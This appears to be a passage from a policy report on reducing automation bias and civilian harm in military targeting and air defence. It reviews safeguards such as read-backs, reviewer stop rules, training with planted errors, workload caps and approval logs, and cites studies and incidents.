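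Reading an order back doesn't help when both people use the same words and mean different things. A Patriot crew could have repeated "Bring your launchers to ready" word for word before the missiles killed Nathan White. The recipient would have needed to state the consequence too, by saying "Launchers to ready. The system will fire at this track." The tactical director could then have objected. The display could show the same sentence on the control, so that operators don't mistake a launch command for preparation when the mode changes.

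In 1992, an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode in which that meant 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different.

New automation can also change what a familiar control does. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people, and the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. An army can test its own assumptions by having ordinary crews use the new automation in a simulator. An extra confirmation button is a weaker remedy, because people who press it hundreds of times a week will soon press it without reading the prompt.

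### Passing doubt on with the alert

Officers at Kenwood received neither the word "possible" nor the cancellation. A fixed message format could prevent this by requiring the alert's source, time, image and current status, and by linking to a live record instead of a screenshot. Dispatchers also need a category for "possible weapon, detected by software". Officers may arrive less prepared for a real gun because of this label, so the message should also state that nobody has ruled one out.

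In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted words such as "likely" more consistently when a numerical range appeared beside them. The Pentagon had planned to standardize the terms its operations and intelligence staff use for certainty, but the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) judged that the steps taken might not meet the plan's intent. The term "reasonable certainty" may therefore still be as vague as it was in Kabul.

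The best field evidence for structured handovers comes from medicine. In a 2014 study of nine children's hospitals, Amy Starmer and colleagues trained doctors to pass on each patient's condition in a set order and had the receiving doctor restate it. Medical errors fell by 23%. The hospitals introduced several changes together, so the format alone may not explain the reduction. Still, being told about the failing IFF at handover would have helped the new watch on Gettysburg.

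### Letting any reviewer stop a strike

A junior analyst's doubt has no effect if only a general can act on it. Five independent reviewers who each catch half of the wrong targets can together stop about 97% of them, but only if any one reviewer can halt a strike. If each also wrongly objects to 5% of the valid targets, they stop about 23% of those too.

That is a serious drawback if stopping is final, but a modest one if it only pauses the strike until somebody brings new evidence. A commander could overrule the objection but would have to answer it in writing, whereas usually the doubter has to do the paperwork. The rule can still fail, because an analyst who expects a bad posting after stopping a general's strike will probably stay silent. Nobody appears to have tested a stop rule experimentally in targeting, so the argument for it rests on judgement and on cases in which a correct doubt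 had no effect.

### Training people to expect wrong answers

Operators who have never seen a machine fail have little reason to check it. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced failures of the diagnostic software during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail, but the training did not eliminate complacency. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. An operator may therefore learn to question a false alert and still miss an attack that triggers no alert.

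Planting errors also counters people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Wrong labels from good software are also rare, so planting some would keep operators in practice and show commanders how many the operators catch.

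The exercises must stay out of the live system. In 1979, test data got into a live warning system and caused a false nuclear alarm. Operators would also learn to distrust a good machine if there were too many planted errors, and would learn only to recognize the exercise if the errors were predictable.

The Navy's research after Vincennes addressed the habit of reading data to fit an expected attack. Researchers taught officers to build a story that explained a contact's behaviour, look for evidence that conflicted with it, and then ask what else could explain the evidence. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations than untrained ones. In related simulator experiments, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams to recognize stress and pass on information before anyone asked for it. These teams improved more than a comparison group.

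These results come from simulators, where a team's score measures success. The training's effect at sea is harder to establish. More than thirty years after the programme began, investigators still found poor teamwork and no forceful backup on Gettysburg. The training may not last, but the cruiser had also spent little time with its strike group, and people who rarely train together gain little from good training methods.

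### What the Army and Navy do with similar machines

Patriot and Aegis perform much the same functions, as a comparison by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita makes clear.

| Function | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | The operator judges position, speed, IFF and electronic signals | The same |
| Automatic identification | One mode labels tracks | Crews can separately turn on IFF queries, labelling and the removal of false tracks |
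| Recommended engagement | The system ranks threats and a person fires | The system identifies threats and tells a person to fire |
| Automatic engagement | The system fires unless a person stops it | The same, within limits the crew has set |

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics called its training "rote drills". The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and warned them that IFF equipment could fail.

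The contrast is real but incomplete. The 1991 Navy manual that warned about faulty IFF also told crews to get as many air units as possible to look at a silent contact. If time was short, however, they had to "assume that the contact is an enemy", which settled any doubt in favour of an attack. In 2024, the crew of an Aegis cruiser relied too much on its technology, despite the Navy's preference for human judgement.

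The comparison also can't establish which doctrine is safer, because it rests on a handful of disasters, and the traffic and threats that Patriot crews faced in 2003 differed from those that the Vincennes faced. A manual mode doesn't guarantee a real check either, since in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the wrong track. The comparison does support changing who identifies a track, which mode is the default and what crews practise. An army can make these changes without waiting for new software.

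### Capping the workload and recording what approvers saw

Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command as saying that AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions. Faster software does not make those people decide faster. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that the campaign against Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

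If each target needs 30 minutes of independent checking, a reviewer working ten hours can handle 20. A command that strikes 300 to 500 targets a day needs 15 to 25 reviewers, a small number for a major military campaign. Without them, it must strike fewer targets. If software saves two hours of preparation per target, the command can use half an hour of that for checking and still work faster than before.

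American medicine already has a cap of this sort. Congress passed a law in 1988 after reports that overworked laboratories were missing cervical cancer, and federal rules now let one person examine at most 100 slides by hand in a day. No comparable experiment exists on targeting, although time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger in Rosbach's study. A cap is easy to defeat, since the officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target could have kept to a limit of 20 targets a day and still checked only the person's sex.

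A log should record what was on the approver's screen, which files they opened, how long they spent and what warnings the system displayed at that moment. Banner and Backbone suggests that Americans ask Congress who keeps such a record. Data tapes from the USS Vincennes showed investigators that Flight 655 had been climbing. In the Patriot case, investigators could not confirm part of what happened because recorders were broken.

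A log may make approvers more careful, as accountability for accuracy did for participants in Skitka's experiments, but only if someone reads it. If only the approver's own command can see the log, outsiders still have to rely on the command's word.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, adopted in August 2022, included several of these safeguards. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes plans for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack and deeper analysis of the risks to them. The Pentagon's plan also provided for red teams, people who independently challenge an attack plan and look for a mistaken target.

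The DoD Office of Inspector General published its review on 13 May 2026. The department had fully completed none of the objectives by the deadline. By February 2025, it had mostly completed seven and partly completed four. It had issued policies, hired specialists, restarted a school for red teams and begun building a shared database of civilian harm.

Some of the delay came from ordinary mismanagement. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee didn't settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing parts of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and the committee had stopped meeting.

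The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Military officials warned that the cuts endangered American troops and missions, because striking the wrong target wastes weapons and can prolong a war. The policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff replied that it already shared lessons and training on bias, but it offered no steps that satisfied the inspector general, who left the recommendations unresolved.

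Politicians and former staff disagreed about the state of the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction programme. Representative Adam Smith told Army secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganization and said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm. A former head of harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's main office, called the inspector general's review a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026).

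The size of the staff cuts makes reorganization a weak explanation. The centre shrank from 40 people to 9 during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays The Intercept's reporting. Those who remained were not allowed to investigate Minab. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help a reviewer search records, but it can't order a halt, and it isn't an independent source if it uses the same data as the targeting software.

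Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. They know the work well, although some may be defending their own programme. According to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (2026), senior officers had wanted to keep it, and the reaction to hundreds of civilian deaths since the cuts might lead to a partial restoration. The deaths alone don't prove that the cuts were responsible, because the United States was also fighting more. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its strikes on boats. To measure the reviewers' effect, the Pentagon would have to record which targets they examined, what they changed and what happened afterwards.

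*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, proposes that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. Stopping a whole campaign could expose troops and reward an enemy who invents casualties. A narrower rule seems easier to defend. After Minab, for example, commanders could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose use nobody had recently confirmed, while continuing to attack missile launchers they could see.

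### When a check could cost lives

The best argument against adding checks is that an enemy may kill people while a crew is still checking. On 23 October 1983, a truck bomb killed 241 American service members at their barracks at Beirut airport. Rifle fire might not have stopped the truck, but the sentries were under orders to keep their rifles unloaded, and by the time one had loaded his, the truck was past him.

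The threshold for firing can be extended to cover a delay. Suppose a crew will fire unless a check shows that the target is harmless. Let P be the probability that the target is hostile and s the chance that the check reveals a harmless one. Let D be the chance that checking lets a real attacker succeed, either because it takes too long or because it gives the wrong answer. With C_false as the cost of striking a non-threat and C_miss as the cost of sparing a threat, the check is worthwhile when

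(1 − P) × s × C_false > P × D × C_miss

If P is 50%, s is 80% and checking lets only 3% of attackers succeed, then checking is worthwhile unless sparing a threat is more than about 27 times as bad as striking a non-threat. If checking lets half of them succeed, that limit falls to 1.6 times. The same five-second question can therefore be sensible when an aircraft is 28 miles away but reckless when a missile is 2 miles away.

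This objection holds for slow checks during fast engagements, but many checks can be done beforehand, without using up reaction time. A battery can load its IFF codes, align its radar, learn which friendly aircraft are returning and adjust its missile criteria to the local threat before anything appears on the screen. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that automated air defences already work within narrow limits that people set in advance, and argues that armies should redesign oversight for faster systems before fully integrating them. In Beirut, a strong barrier would have given the sentries more time to decide, which is usually safer than ordering frightened people to decide faster.

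Preparation can fail when conditions change. A list of friendly aircraft goes out of date when commanders send returning jets on a new mission, as they did before USS Gettysburg fired. Crews in fast engagements therefore need automatic updates and a clear point at which the old settings expire.

Planned strikes allow checks before approval and again before launch. Police can usually check an alert's status on the way and look from behind cover on arrival. Pursuing a suspected car bomb, as in Kabul, falls between these two cases. The danger may be real, but hours of surveillance leave time to assign someone to argue for an innocent explanation.

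Even in a planned campaign, delaying a strike can lead to deaths if the target is a missile launcher that survives to fire the next day, but it rarely does if the target is a building with no recent military activity. Lyngaas reports that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain commanders may use AI, so they have to make this distinction themselves.

### How much support each safeguard has

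In the table, "experiment" means a controlled test of the safeguard or something close to it, usually outside combat. "Field data" means counts from real work, and "judgement" means reasoning from cases or expert opinion.

| Failure | Safeguard | Support | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old or faulty data look normal | Show age, source and health | Experiment | Clutter; faults the system can't detect |
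| People overrate a label | Show uncertainty | Experiment, with mixed results | Overconfident software; no other evidence to consult |
| People adopt the machine's answer | Have them judge first | Experiment, with mixed results | Weak or stubborn first judgements |
| A repeated error looks like confirmation | Require a separate source | Judgement, supported by cases and arithmetic | A hidden common origin |
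| Nobody looks for contrary evidence | Have software search for reasons to reject | Judgement; experiments support the method in people | Staff who treat silence as clearance |
| A crew fires without contact | Hold fire except in self-defence | Judgement | Disobedience; jamming; a vague exception |
| Someone mishears an order | Read it back | Field data from hospitals | Shared words with different meanings |
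| A crew misunderstands the firing mode | State what the weapon will do | Judgement, supported by accidents | Confirmation by habit |
| Doubt gets lost along the way | Use fixed fields and numbers | Experiment on wording; field data on handovers | Missing categories; old screenshots |
| A doubter can't stop a strike | Let any reviewer pause it | Judgement | Fear for one's career |
| Operators stop checking | Train with planted errors | Experiment | Predictable exercises; silent failures |
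| A crew sees the attack it expects | Train it to test other explanations | Experiment | Too little practice together |
| Reviewers have too many targets | Cap the number for each person | Judgement | Quick approvals within the cap |
| Planners overlook civilians | Keep independent reviewers | Judgement | Staff cuts; exclusion from planning |
| Nobody knows what an approver saw | Log it and hold them to accuracy | Experiment on accountability; judgement on logs | Secrecy; approvers without means to check |
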